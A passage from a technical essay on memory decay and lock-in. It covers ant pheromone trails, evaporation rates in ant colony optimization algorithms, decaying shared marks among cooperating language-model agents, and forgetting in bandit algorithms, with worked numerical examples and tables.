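Everything above depends on the square in the choice rule. If ants chose in proportion to k plus the trail, the steady state would require u = T(k + u)/(2k + T), and the only solution is u = T/2. A lead of d would bring an extra share of only d/(2k + T), so the extra pheromone would always be less than the extra evaporation, however slow evaporation is. Identical branches would always drift back toward 50:50, as in the urn with permanent balls.

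For a general exponent n, the even split becomes unstable at T = 2k/(n − 1). With n = 4 and k still at 20, this threshold is about 13. It goes to infinity as n approaches 1.

A proportional rule also removes the trap in the example with the better food. At T = 200, it ends with 91% of the ants on the better branch wherever the colony started, while the squared rule leaves 1% there. *Distributed algorithms from arboreal ants for the shortest path problem* shows that, in a model of ants moving through a network of branches, the ants are guaranteed to converge on the shortest path only if they travel in both directions and divide in proportion to the pheromone. Other rules can still lead to approximately shortest paths.

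Fits to double-bridge experiments give exponents of about 2 for Argentine ants and for the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, and an experiment with ants in a corridor gave 4. But these fits describe the behavior of the whole colony, which can settle on one branch for several reasons, so they don't establish which rule individual ants follow. *Pheromone communication in ants* points out that there is little direct evidence on how ants respond to different concentrations.

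Perna and colleagues looked at individuals. They filmed twelve groups of 1,000 Argentine ants exploring an empty arena one meter across, and recorded about 600,000 short movements. Pheromone is invisible, so they estimated its level at each point from the number of ants that had passed over it. An ant turned toward the side with more pheromone by an angle proportional to

(L − R)/(L + R)

where L and R are the amounts ahead of it on the left and right. This is Weber's law, under which the response depends on the difference relative to the total. The response is linear, which seems to rule out lock-in on a bridge.

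Perna and colleagues resolve the contradiction by accounting for the ants' imprecise movement. An ant approaching a fork drifts toward the side with more pheromone but also wanders at random. Its position on arrival follows a bell curve, and the probability that it goes left is the area of the curve to the left of the fork. Shifting the curve a little to one side moves a lot of that area across the middle, so a linear pull produces an S-shaped choice function. In their simulation of a double bridge, about 70% of the ants ended up on one branch. Their equations also give an even split at low traffic, which becomes unstable once traffic passes a critical level, as with the squared rule.

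So the square probably summarizes what happens at a fork fairly well, but it isn't a property of the ant's sense of smell. A wider fork or a noisier walk would change it. von Thienen, Metzler and Witte (2015) reach a similar conclusion by finding that a response curve of the kind psychologists use for human perception also explains the shortest-path experiments satisfactorily.

Under Weber's law, an ant responds to the ratio between the amounts of pheromone on its two sides. Evaporation reduces both amounts by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. An ant therefore follows a trail at half strength about as well as a fresh one, and its preference for the trail weakens little until the pheromone is too faint to detect.

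### Two pheromones with different lifetimes

A single evaporation rate forces a compromise between keeping good routes and dropping old ones, and ant species differ widely in the compromise they make. The trails of *Aphaenogaster albisetosus*, a desert ant, last for minutes, while those of leaf-cutter ants, which harvest permanent food sources, last for days. Some species seem to avoid the compromise by laying two pheromones.

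One of them is the big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, an invasive species that feeds on short-lived food sources. Biologists let its colonies explore one branch of a Y-shaped bridge and then collect sugar solution from it for an hour. They then took the food away and offered the used branch alongside an unmarked one. For the next two hours, they brushed away each ant once it had chosen, so no ant could renew the trail. The ants preferred the used branch for about 85 minutes.

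In a second test, ants had also explored the other branch but found no food there, and the preference for the food branch disappeared after 30 minutes. Ants probably lay a lasting pheromone wherever they explore and a shorter-lived one when they have found food. After half an hour the food pheromone would have mostly gone, leaving the two branches smelling alike. The estimated half-lives were 10 minutes for the food pheromone and 17 minutes for the exploration pheromone. Nobody identified the two chemicals in these experiments, so the evidence comes entirely from behavior.

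How long a trace's effect lasts depends on its initial strength as well as its decay rate. Pharaoh's ants also mark unrewarding branches with a repellent. Its effect at a fork lasts 78 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for their short-lived attractive pheromone. The two effects fade at about the same rate, but the repellent's starts out almost twice as strong.

In the big-headed ant, the lasting pheromone made colonies quicker to gather at food and more likely to agree on a branch, even when neither branch was better. Given two identical food sources, each of the 15 colonies that had explored the bridge beforehand settled on one branch, compared with 11 of 15 without that exploration.

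The biologists then moved the food from branch A to branch B after 45 minutes, and back to A after another 45. All 15 colonies followed it both times, taking an average of 20.8 minutes to switch the first time and 12.2 minutes the second.

These colonies avoided getting stuck because the old branch no longer led to food. Ants that found nothing there had no reason to lay food pheromone, so the old trail faded without being renewed. On the double bridge, by contrast, the long path still led to food.

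The faster return to A fits a model in which the two pheromones interact. Ants carrying food lay less exploration pheromone, so it builds up on the branch the colony isn't using. When food appears there, the existing pheromone recruits ants quickly. In the model, the return to A took 11 minutes with this interaction and 22 minutes without it.

However, both versions of the model had two pheromones, and no experiment removed one from a living colony. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the interaction between the pheromones than for the claim that two are better than one. The experiment also didn't rule out that the ants remembered branch A.

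### A habit that survives without its trail

*Private information alone can trigger trapping of ant colonies in local feeding optima* (Czaczkes et al., 2016) tested the role of memory directly. Colonies first learned to visit a poor feeder, and a better one became available later. Colonies could stay trapped on the poorer feeder even with the pheromone removed, because individual ants remembered where they had found food and went back there.

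When the ants chose between a long and a short path to the same food, however, their memories did not trap them on the long one. Their memories were probably not detailed enough to distinguish two paths that lead to the same place. Pheromone therefore remains the more plausible explanation for the trap that Goss and colleagues found, although they worked with a different species.

Ant species also differ in how they escape an established trail. In *Lasius niger*, Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that U-turns contributed much more to choosing the shorter path than trail laying in both directions did. An ant that turns back partway can choose again without waiting for the old trail to evaporate.

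It is less clear how memory and pheromone combine within one ant. *How memory and motivation modulate the responses to trail pheromones* (von Thienen, Metzler and Witte, 2016) reports that memory and motivation both affect how ants of three species respond to a trail. But *Pheromone trail following is not modulated by previous visit to food location* (Poissonnier, Winter and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect of an earlier visit in *Lasius niger*. If that holds up, memory gives ants of this species a separate reason to take a path without changing their response to pheromone.

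*Composite collective decision-making* combines a simulated colony with measurements of how persistently *Lasius niger* foragers return to food from memory. The simulated ants foraged more efficiently using memory and pheromone together than using either alone. The colony could agree quickly on a very good source while different ants specialized in different patches.

The drawback is that the trail and the ants' memory can each rebuild the other. Under the squared rule with k = 20 and T = 100, suppose that 20% of the ants always return to the old branch from memory. If someone wipes both branches clean, the remaining 80% divide evenly at first, so the old branch immediately gets 60% of the traffic. Since T is well above the threshold, the ants that follow pheromone amplify this lead, and the old branch ends up with about 97% of the traffic again. Replacing every ant with a newcomer but leaving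 the trail in place wouldn't erase the old route either, because the newcomers would follow the trail and learn the same route.

When several stores hold the same habit, clearing one may not end it. Czaczkes and colleagues could tell which store mattered only because they removed the pheromone and watched what the ants did next. The same test applies to a software agent that has a habit in both its notes and its weights. If the agent still makes the old choice after someone deletes the notes, it may soon write them again.

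## Pheromone evaporation in ant colony algorithms and in teams of language-model agents

Ant colony optimization is a family of search algorithms modeled on the way ants lay trails. The programmer chooses the pheromone's evaporation rate, which chemistry sets in a living colony. For simple versions of these algorithms, mathematicians have worked out how long the search takes at each rate. Evaporation that is too slow or too fast can make the search hopelessly long. Whether slow or fast evaporation is the problem depends mainly on which solutions receive pheromone.

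### How artificial ants build a solution

The usual test case is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. The road between cities i and j has a length dᵢⱼ and a pheromone level τᵢⱼ. Each artificial ant starts in a random city and keeps moving to cities it has not yet visited. From city i, it goes to city j with probability

(τᵢⱼ)^a (1/dᵢⱼ)^b / Σₗ (τᵢₗ)^a (1/dᵢₗ)^b

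where the sum runs over all the cities l that it could still visit. The exponents a and b set how much pheromone and distance count. If both are 1, a road that is twice as long as another but has twice the pheromone is equally attractive.

Once every ant has completed its tour, the program updates all the roads at the same time:

τᵢⱼ ← (1 − ρ)τᵢⱼ + Σₖ 1/Lₖ

The sum runs over the ants k that used the road, and Lₖ is the length of ant k's tour, so shorter tours leave more pheromone. This is the original algorithm, Ant System, as described in *MAX–MIN Ant System* (Stützle and Hoos, 2000). (That paper uses ρ for the share of pheromone that remains, so its evaporation rate is 1 − ρ.) If all m ants keep using a road on tours of length L, its level settles at m/(ρL), just as the total on the double bridge settles at q/ρ.

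Ant System can stagnate, meaning that all the ants keep building the same tour and can no longer find a better one. One early improvement gave extra pheromone to the best tour found so far. This led to better tours faster, but when the extra deposit was too large, the colony soon stagnated on a mediocre tour.

A common way to measure how close a colony is to stagnation is to count the roads at each city whose pheromone level is more than, for example, 5% of the way from the weakest trail to the strongest, and average this count over all cities. If roads have the same pheromone in both directions, the average falls toward 2 as the colony stagnates, because a tour uses two roads at each city. This gives a warning before the tours become identical.

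### A floor under every trail

In the MAX-MIN Ant System, only the ant with the best tour deposits pheromone after each iteration. On its own, this would make stagnation more likely, so Stützle and Hoos keep the pheromone on every road between a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound limits how much more pheromone a favored road can have than the others. The lower bound is an exploration floor, because every road keeps some pheromone and therefore some chance of being chosen.

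The best lower bound on pheromone depends on the size of the problem. Suppose an ant makes 100 choices, each among 50 roads, and distances are ignored. Roads on the established tour are at the upper bound, and all others are at the lower bound. If the lower bound is 1/1,600 of the upper, the ant departs from the tour at about three of its 100 choices and reproduces the whole tour about 5% of the time, so the colony searches close to its best tour. If the lower bound is 1/100 of the upper, the ant departs at about a third of its choices, and pheromone barely guides the search.

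Proofs about running time mostly use a simpler task, in which a solution is a string of n bits. The usual score is the number of ones, a function called OneMax. OneMax is easy to solve without an ant colony, so the problem's difficulty can hardly explain an algorithm's failure on it.

*Simple Max-Min Ant Systems and the Optimization of Linear Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Kötzing, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a version with one ant per iteration. For each bit, the ant chooses 1 with probability p. The program then reinforces the best solution found so far, whether or not the latest ant improved on it. The new value of p is (1 − ρ)p + ρ if that solution has a 1 at this position, and (1 − ρ)p if it has a 0. This is the recency-weighted average with α = ρ, except that p must stay between 1/n and 1 − 1/n.

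If no better solution turns up, every p reaches one of its bounds within (ln n)/ρ iterations, called the freezing time. For n = 100 and ρ = 0.02, this is 230 iterations. Because of the bounds, an ant in a frozen colony still changes each bit with probability 1/100. Without them, the colony could be stuck with a wrong bit forever, like the urn without permanent balls. An ant corrects one particular wrong bit and leaves the other 99 alone with probability 0.01 × 0.99^99, or about one in 270.

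Kötzing and colleagues use this to prove that the search takes at most on the order of (n³ log n)/ρ iterations for any score that is a weighted sum of the bits. Their experiments also suggest that, for a given n, the number of iterations grows no faster than 1/ρ, so halving the evaporation rate ρ would at most about double it.

### When evaporation is too slow

That moderate effect depends on reinforcing the best solution in every iteration. An algorithm called 1-ANT reinforces a solution only when an ant finds it and it is at least as good as every earlier one. Pheromone levels don't change between these updates, because evaporation also happens only then.

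Neumann and Witt (2009), in *Runtime Analysis of a Simple Ant Colony Optimization Algorithm*, proved that the time 1-ANT needs on OneMax depends critically on the evaporation rate ρ. That time is exponential if ρ is smaller than 1/n by a factor that grows as a power of n, and polynomial if ρ is larger than 1/n by such a factor.

These values of ρ look tiny, but 1-ANT rescales its pheromone after each update, which makes the effect much stronger. The fraction of its value that a bit's choice probability loses when the reinforced solution has the other bit value is

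2nρ / (1 − ρ + 2nρ)

At ρ = 1/n, this is about two thirds. In the terms used so far, 1-ANT works well only with a decay rate of more than half per update, and a rate of a few percent already risks poor performance.

With n = 100, the first ants choose at random, so their solutions contain 50 ones on average. Eventually, one of them finds a solution with 60. If the effective decay rate is two thirds, the update raises the average to about 57, and beating the record is fairly easy. If the effective rate is 2%, which corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.0001, the average rises only to 50.2. A later solution counts only if it has at least 60 ones, and ten such updates raise the average by only about 2. Each new record also makes the next one harder to reach. The table gives the chance that a solution built at random matches the record.

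| Record, out of 100 | Chance that a random solution matches it |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 35 |
| 65 | 1 in 570 |
| 70 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 75 | 1 in 3.5 million |

The ant therefore learns less and less often, and it has learned too little to make the next record likely. The floor guarantees that the ant will eventually find the best solution, but the upper bound on the expected time is nⁿ solutions, which is too large to help.

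Doerr, Neumann and colleagues (2007), in *On the Runtime Analysis of the 1-ANT ACO Algorithm*, found a similar threshold for LeadingOnes, a score that counts the ones before the first zero. 1-ANT fails if ρ is well below 1/(n log n), and restarting it many times doesn't help. They explain that the ant finds good solutions faster than it can store them in the pheromone.

A numerical example illustrates their proof. Suppose each update raises a bit's probability by at most 1/1,600. After 400 updates, a probability that started at 1/2 can be at most 3/4. If the string is long enough, the record should by then have reached at least 100 leading ones. To match it, an ant must get all 100 of those bits right again, and the chance of that is at most 0.75^100, or about one in three trillion. In practice, the ant would get stuck well before this point.

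Very fast evaporation, by contrast, does not harm 1-ANT. When ρ is about 1/3 or higher, every update pushes all the probabilities to their bounds. Neumann and Witt show that 1-ANT then behaves exactly like the (1+1) EA, a simple evolutionary algorithm that copies its best solution, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it is at least as good. This algorithm takes on the order of n log n steps on OneMax. 1-ANT can safely forget everything except its latest best solution, because only a solution at least as good can replace it.

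### When evaporation is too fast

In a version that keeps no record of the best solution so far, two ants each build a solution in every iteration, and the better of the two gets the pheromone, even if both are worse than one the colony found earlier. *Update Strength in EDAs and ACO* (Sudholt and Witt, 2018) analyzes this rule on OneMax. As before, each bit's p becomes (1 − ρ)p + ρ if the winning solution has a 1 there and (1 − ρ)p if it has a 0.

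The difficulty is that a single bit often has no effect on which ant wins. This happens when one ant leads by two or more on all the other bits combined, or when the first ant leads by one, because the first ant also wins ties. In these cases the winner has a 1 at this position with probability p, so p changes only by chance, in exactly the same steps as the share of red in the urn with decay.

If the ants are tied on the other bits, or the first is one behind, this bit decides which ant wins. The winner then has a 1 unless both ants chose 0, which has probability (1 − p)². At p = 1/2, a 1 gets the pheromone in 75% of these informative steps, compared with 50% of the random ones. The average pheromone gain for a 1 in an informative step is ρp(1 − p).

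With 100 bits and all probabilities at 1/2, about 11% of steps are informative, and with 10,000 bits about 1% are. The share falls as 1/√n because longer strings are less likely to be that close in score. The colony therefore has to build up what it learns about a bit over many steps, most of which move p at random.

This is a contest between selection and genetic drift, and population geneticists have a formula for it. Let s be the share of informative steps. If the floor is ignored and s stays constant, a bit that starts at p = 1/2 settles on the wrong value with a probability of about

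1/(1 + e^(s/ρ))

For 100 bits, with s = 0.113, this gives:

| Evaporation rate ρ | Chance that a bit settles on 0 | Wrong bits expected out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 24 |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.001% | 0.001 |

The true numbers are probably somewhat lower, since informative steps become more frequent as other bits settle, but the formula still shows why a modest change in ρ matters so much. For the expected number of wrong bits among n to be below one, e^(s/ρ) must be larger than n. Since s is about 1.13/√n, ρ has to be below about 1.13/(√n ln n).

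Sudholt and Witt proved a result of the same form. With an evaporation rate ρ of order 1/(√n log n), and a small enough constant in front, the colony solves OneMax in a time of order n log n. A lower rate avoids drift but takes longer, in proportion to √n/ρ. A rate well above 1/(√n log n) doesn't speed up the search further, because many bits settle on the wrong value. When the pheromone for a bit's right value is at its lower limit, each ant tries that value only about once in n solutions, and correcting all the wrong bits takes at least on the order of n log n steps.

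If ρ is higher still, of order 1/log n or more, the algorithm behaves chaotically and needs exponential time, even on OneMax. The proofs don't specify the constants, so they don't give exact limits for a particular n. For n = 100, 1/(√n ln n) is about 0.02 and 1/ln n is about 0.2. For n = 10,000, they are about 0.001 and 0.1.

The two algorithms therefore need opposite settings. An effective decay rate of 2% suits the two-ant rule at n = 100, but at that rate 1-ANT stores new records far too slowly. The two-ant rule updates at every step and often reinforces a bit by chance, so it has to average over many steps. 1-ANT updates rarely and reinforces only solutions that at least match the record, so each update should have a large effect.

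Sudholt and Witt expect their speed limits to hold for any problem that, like OneMax, has a single best solution, although they haven't proved it. Problems with many equally good solutions may allow faster evaporation, because a bit that settles by chance is less likely to be wrong.

### Recovery after a change

All these searches have a fixed target. When the target moves, old trails hinder the search, and the evaporation rate determines how long they last. A trail at 100 times the floor takes about 228 steps to fall to the floor at ρ = 0.02, and 7 steps at ρ = 0.5.

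The colony can recover sooner than that, but faster evaporation helps a great deal only if the ants discover the new option quickly. Suppose the right value of one bit changes when its probability is at the floor, 1%, and the program reinforces the best solution in every iteration. Once an ant has tried the new value, that value's probability passes one half after 34 iterations at ρ = 0.02 and after a single iteration at ρ = 0.5. With one ant per iteration, discovery takes 100 iterations on average, so the total recovery time is about 134 iterations at the slow rate and 101 at the fast one. With ten ants per iteration, discovery takes only about 10 iterations, and the totals are roughly 45 and 12.

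The example also assumes that the program rescores its old best solution after the change. If it kept the old score, a solution that had become worthless could remain the recorded best, and the ants would keep reinforcing it.

A result on shortest paths has the same two parts. Roostapour, Pourhassan and Neumann (2018), in *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, survey work on a colony that has to find the shortest route from every point of a network to one destination. After a single change to the network, the expected number of iterations until all routes are right again is at most of the order of

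(ℓ + log n)/τ_min + ℓ ln(τ_max/τ_min)/ρ

where n is the number of points, ℓ is the largest number of links in any of the new shortest routes, and τ_min and τ_max are the pheromone bounds. (The survey has the smaller of ℓ and log n in the first term. For long routes that would contradict its own lower bound for ρ = 1, so it is probably a misprint.) The first term is the time to discover new links whose pheromone is at the floor. The second is the time for trails to adjust, multiplied by ℓ because the corrections spread outward from the destination link by link.

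With n = 100, ℓ = 10, pheromone bounds of 0.01 and 0.99, and the unknown constant factor left out, the first term is about 1,460. The second is about 2,300 at ρ = 0.02 and 92 at ρ = 0.5. Raising the rate from 0.02 to 0.5 therefore cuts the total by more than half, but raising it to 1 barely reduces the total further. The lower bound on recovery time confirms this, since even at ρ = 1, where old trails vanish at once, recovery can take on the order of ℓ/τ_min iterations.

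Fast evaporation has its own drawback when the target keeps alternating. Kötzing and Molter (2012) constructed a problem called MAZE to show this in *ACO beats EA on a dynamic pseudo-boolean function*. At first, the best string is all ones. Then the best value of the first bit begins to alternate in the pattern 0, 0, 1, so 0 is right two times out of three. After a long phase, the first bit's best value settles at 0 and the second bit's begins to alternate, and so on until the best string is all zeros. In each phase, only the two strings that the target alternates between get a top score. All others score by their number of ones.

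The (1+1) EA keeps only one string, and there is a substantial chance that it holds the wrong one of the two when a phase ends. That string no longer gets a top score in the next phase, so the algorithm goes back to collecting ones, which destroys the zeros it had correctly built up. Recovering would take an extremely unlikely jump, so the algorithm almost certainly needs exponential time.

The ant colony follows the target if ρ is of order 1/n. Its memory then covers about n steps, or many rounds of the pattern, so the pheromone reflects that 0 is right more often than 1. At ρ close to 1, such a colony behaves much like the (1+1) EA and would presumably lose track of the target in the same way.

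Lissovoi and Witt (2015), in *MMAS Versus Population-Based EA on a Family of Dynamic Fitness Functions*, proved that an evolutionary algorithm also succeeds, without gradual forgetting, if it keeps two different strings instead of one. It can then hold both candidates until the phase is over. With more than two symbols per position, the evolutionary algorithm has to keep more strings, while the ant algorithm works without modification.

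Lissovoi and Witt, in *Runtime analysis of ant colony optimization on dynamic shortest path problems*, show that a constant number of ants per point is enough to track simple oscillations between routes. But for some more complicated oscillations, no colony whose size is polynomial in the size of the network can keep up.

Recovery can also fail because the agents keep renewing a trail that no longer leads to anything. Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, modeled a swarm of *C. elegans* worms choosing among three food patches. A worm marks the patch it chooses with pheromone, however little food it finds there. After 100 of 500 rounds, they moved the food from one patch to another. Only 13 of 100 simulated swarms gathered at the new patch. Swarms regained the ability to switch when a minority of worms ignored the pheromone. This minority acts as an exploration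 floor for the group, even though no individual worm alternates between following and exploring.

### Rates and floors that fall over time

If the problem doesn't change, a fixed floor keeps the ants making random departures long after they have found the best solution. Without a floor, though, a constant evaporation rate can remove the best route before any ant has completed it, just as decay can remove a color from the urn.

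One remedy is to lower the evaporation rate over time. *Convergence and Running Time of Time-dependent Ant Colony Algorithms* (Manthey, van Rhijn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a colony with no minimum pheromone level finds an optimal solution with probability 1 if its evaporation rate in cycle k is c/k and the constant c is small enough for the length of the route. For a route of four steps, c = 0.1 is small enough. With that value, an unused link still has nearly half its pheromone after 1,000 cycles and nearly a quarter after a million. At a constant rate of 0.02, it would have less than two billionths left after 1,000 cycles.

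But an algorithm that is guaranteed to succeed eventually can still take a very long time. A falling evaporation rate preserves misleading trails as well as unused good links. Manthey and colleagues studied falling rates on the shortest-path problem, using an algorithm that places an ant at every point of the network. For a wide class of falling rates, they constructed networks on which the ants need at least 2^(c√n) cycles, for some constant c, before all of them have seen their shortest routes.

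The alternative is to keep evaporation constant and lower the floor over time. Manthey and colleagues set the floor in cycle m at 1/(n² ln(m + 1)). With an upper bound of 1, all ants find their shortest routes within an expected number of cycles of order at most n⁴ ln n + (n/ρ) ln n, which is polynomial. Because of the logarithm, the floor is only about 20 times lower after a million cycles than in the first, so neglected links remain available for a long time. In the end, pheromone disappears from every link that isn't part of the final solution.

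These results apply to networks that stay the same, and the exponential bound is for specially constructed cases. In a changing environment, a falling rate also makes the colony harder to correct the longer it runs, as happens with an agent that uses a plain average. At a rate of 0.1/k, an unused trail takes about 1,000 times the colony's age so far to lose half its pheromone. A falling floor causes a milder problem because old trails still evaporate at the usual speed, although new options take longer to discover.

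### Decaying marks among language-model agents

Language-model agents that share a workspace can coordinate through the marks they leave in it, which biologists call stigmergy. A strong pheromone trail attracts more ants, but a "done" mark on a shared document keeps other agents away, so lock-in in this case means that agents leave poor work uncorrected.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a system of this kind for scheduling meetings. The system divides a week's schedule into 20 two-hour blocks. Each block has a "pressure" score, which rises with empty slots, double bookings and uneven use of rooms. Agents propose changes to high-pressure blocks. The system tests the proposals on copies of the schedule and applies those that lower the pressure. A newly improved block gets a higher fitness score and a short cooldown.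 The fitness score then decays with a half-life of five seconds, so that agents eventually look at the block again.

To find out whether decay matters, Rodriguez switched features off and ran each version 30 times on easy problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 96.7% |
| Without decay | 86.7% |
| Without cooldowns | 96.7% |
| Without examples of earlier successful changes | 90.0% |
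| Without any of the three | 90.0% |

The first two figures correspond to 29 and 26 solved problems out of 30. If decay had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about a third of the time (p = 0.35). The version without any of the three features also did slightly better than the one that lacked only decay, as one might expect if most of these differences are noise. In separate trials on easy problems, with one, two or four agents, the system with decay solved 78 of 90, also 86.7%. If the true rates were 96.7% and 86.7%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 115 runs of each version.

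Rodriguez's explanation for the possible benefit is that without decay, blocks that agents improved early keep a high fitness score and look finished even when meetings are still missing. That is plausible, but the published pseudocode selects blocks by pressure and cooldown alone, so it doesn't show how a high fitness score would keep agents from working on a block. When progress stalled, the system also made the models' proposals more varied and then moved to a larger model, so decay may have added little.

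The successful changes also serve as marks, because the system inserts them into later prompts as examples. An example loses 5% of its weight per round, and the system drops it when the weight falls below 0.1. If the weight starts at 1, the example lasts 45 rounds, and a run has at most 50. When the system solved easy problems, it took about 18 rounds on average, so it would have finished most of them before dropping any examples.

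Rodriguez predicts that agents will keep reworking good blocks if fitness decays too fast, and never return to bad ones if it decays too slowly. The experiments used only one decay rate, however, so they don't show where either problem begins. They also used small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Stronger models might notice an unfinished block without decay, or they might be just as likely to accept a mark that wrongly labels it as done.

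Other shared workspaces have no decay. Software agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, coordinate by reading the same records. For example, a contract might list a task as open for any capable agent to claim. Paredes García (2026), in *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, points out that such records don't evaporate. If a task has expired but nobody has paid the fee to change its status, agents may keep trying to claim it indefinitely.

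Paredes García therefore recommends giving each record an expiry date, which on a blockchain can be a block number. A contract could also number its working periods and ignore records from earlier ones, or let someone cancel a record. In case an agent claims a task and never finishes it, the contract can take a deposit and reopen the task after a deadline.

A more gradual option is to lower the reward for a task as it ages. Suppose the reward falls by 1% per block. An agent that needs at least half the original payment to cover its costs will stop taking the task after 69 blocks, while one that needs only a fifth will take it for up to 160. Agents therefore drop the task at different times, as ants would a weakening trail, and nobody has to choose a single expiry date. The drawback is that the reward falls whether the task is out of date or merely unpopular. A difficult task that still needs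 doing could end up paying too little for the only agents able to do it.

These proposals are untested, since Paredes García's analysis includes no simulation or measurements. Unlike the evaporation of real pheromones, they also cost money, because every change to a blockchain record requires a fee. An expiry date avoids most of these fees if agents check it against the current block themselves, because no one then has to update the record when it expires.

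## Discounting and sliding windows in bandits with changing rewards

Some algorithms treat an option they haven't tried for a while as uncertain, which makes them more likely to try it again. With these algorithms, faster forgetting leads to more exploration, which helps the agent detect changes but reduces its reward when nothing has changed. Ants, by contrast, become less likely to take a path when its pheromone evaporates.

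### The bandit problem

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds and sees only the reward of the action it chose. For example, a news site that shows each visitor one of ten headlines learns whether the visitor clicked that headline, but not whether they would have clicked another. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total reward lost compared with choosing each round's best action. If the best headline gets clicks from 6% of visitors and the site shows one that gets 4%, the expected regret grows by 0.02 clicks.

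Researchers measure how much the rewards change in two ways. When changes are abrupt and the rewards stay constant in between, they count the changes. For gradual change, they use a variation budget, which *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) defines as a limit V on the total change in the average rewards. Each round adds the largest change in any one action's average to the total. A success rate that falls from 90% to 10% adds 0.8, whether it falls overnight or over a year.

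### How the two algorithms choose

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyze two ways of adding forgetting to a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". UCB gives every action a score in each round and takes the action with the highest one. In round t, the score of action i is

mean(i) + B√(ξ ln t / N(i))

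The mean is the plain average of the rewards from action i, and N(i) is the number of times the agent has tried it. B is the largest possible reward, and ξ is a constant of about one half. The second term is the uncertainty bonus, which is large for an action with few trials because its true value could be well above its average so far.

Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, gives a trial from k rounds ago the weight γ^k, where γ = 1 − ρ. N(i) becomes the total weight of action i's trials, and the mean becomes a weighted average. The score is

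mean(i) + 2B√(ξ ln n / N(i))

where n is the total weight of all trials, which levels off at the memory length, 1/ρ.

Sliding-Window UCB, Garivier and Moulines's own proposal, calculates the mean and N(i) from the last w rounds only. Once w rounds have passed, the score is

mean(i) + B√(ξ ln w / N(i))

The bonus in Discounted UCB is twice as large as the sliding window's because it allows for both noise and the error from outdated rewards, with half of the bonus for each. Discounting shrinks the weight of outdated rewards but never removes it. A sliding window doesn't need the second half because it contains no outdated rewards once w rounds have passed since the last change.

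When the agent stops taking an action, Discounted UCB shrinks the action's weighted rewards and its N(i) by the fraction ρ per round. The mean is the ratio of the two, so it stays the same, but the bonus grows because N(i) is in its denominator. After one half-life the bonus is 41% larger. Eventually the action's score overtakes the others, and the agent tries it again. Under Sliding-Window UCB, the action's old trials drop out of the window one by one. An action with no trials left in the window gets an infinite score, so the agent tries every action at least about once per window.

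Decay causes these retries only because the score includes a bonus. A recency-weighted average alone gives the agent no reason to return to an unused action, and decay in the urn makes an undrawn color even less likely to come up.

*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows that random exploration isn't enough for an agent that uses plain averages, even if it has an exploration floor. In one example, the first action always pays 1/2, while the second pays 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second half. For each zero the agent records from the second action before the change, it needs a reward of 1 afterward to bring the average up to 1/2. A higher floor brings more trials after the change but also more zeros before it, and the paper proves that the agent's worst-case regret is at least T/8 whatever the floor. A recency-weighted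 average with α = 0.1 would need only seven trials of the second action after the change to pass 1/2.

### Settings for 10,000 rounds and four changes

If the designer knows the number of rounds T and the number of changes m in advance, Garivier and Moulines recommend

γ = 1 − √(m/T)/(4B) and w = 2B√(T ln T / m)

With T = 10,000 rounds, m = 4 changes and rewards between 0 and 1 (so B = 1), √(m/T) is 0.02, which gives γ = 0.995 and a memory length of 200 rounds. T ln T / m is about 23,000, and the window is twice its square root, or about 303 rounds.

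With these settings, regret grows at most on the order of √(mT) ln T for Discounted UCB and √(mT ln T) for Sliding-Window UCB. If the number of rounds increases a hundredfold and the number of changes stays at four, both bounds increase tenfold, ignoring the logarithms.

The constants in these guarantees matter a good deal at 10,000 rounds. For the window, the guarantee limits how often the agent takes a given action while another one is better. With ξ = 0.6, the limit is roughly

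(2.4/Δ² + 2) × (T ln w)/w + mw

where Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between that action and the best one. The first term is the cost of relearning what the window has dropped. The second allows for a full window of wrong choices after each change.

At w = 303 and Δ = 0.5, the limit is about 3,500 of the 10,000 rounds. At Δ = 0.2 it is about 13,300, which exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. The formula for the recommended window leaves out Δ, and the resulting window suits differences of roughly 0.7. Smaller differences take more data to detect, so a longer window helps. A window of 1,000 would lower the limit at Δ = 0.2 to about 8,400. For Discounted UCB with γ = 0.995, the limit exceeds 10,000 even at Δ = 1. The formulas therefore help in working out how the settings should change with T and m, but they predict an agent's losses poorly.

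Garivier and Moulines used longer memories in their simulations than the formulas give. In one simulation, three actions succeeded 50%, 30% and 40% of the time, except that the third succeeded 90% of the time between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. For two changes in 10,000 rounds, the formulas give a memory length of 283 rounds for discounting and a window of 429 rounds, but the simulation used 400 and 1,214. Both algorithms quickly concentrated on the best action after each change.

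UCB without forgetting also reacted very quickly to the first change, because it had tried the third action so rarely that its bonus was still large. But it took a very long time to return to the first action after round 5,000, because it had up to 2,000 rewards from the third action's good period. With that many, the third action's average would need about 8,000 more rewards at a 40% success rate to fall to 50%, and only 5,000 rounds were left.

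### What the retries cost

Suppose two actions succeed 60% and 40% of the time. Ignoring chance, an agent with one of these algorithms divides its choices so that both actions have the same score. Under Discounted UCB with γ = 0.995 and ξ = 1/2, the bonus is 3.26/√N(i), and the two weights add up to 200. The scores are equal when the better action has a weight of 151 and the worse one 49:

0.6 + 3.26/√151 ≈ 0.4 + 3.26/√49 ≈ 0.865

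The agent therefore spends 49/200, or 24%, of its rounds on the worse action for as long as it runs. The same calculation gives these figures for the other algorithms. In the last column, the better action's success rate drops to 20% after 5,000 rounds.

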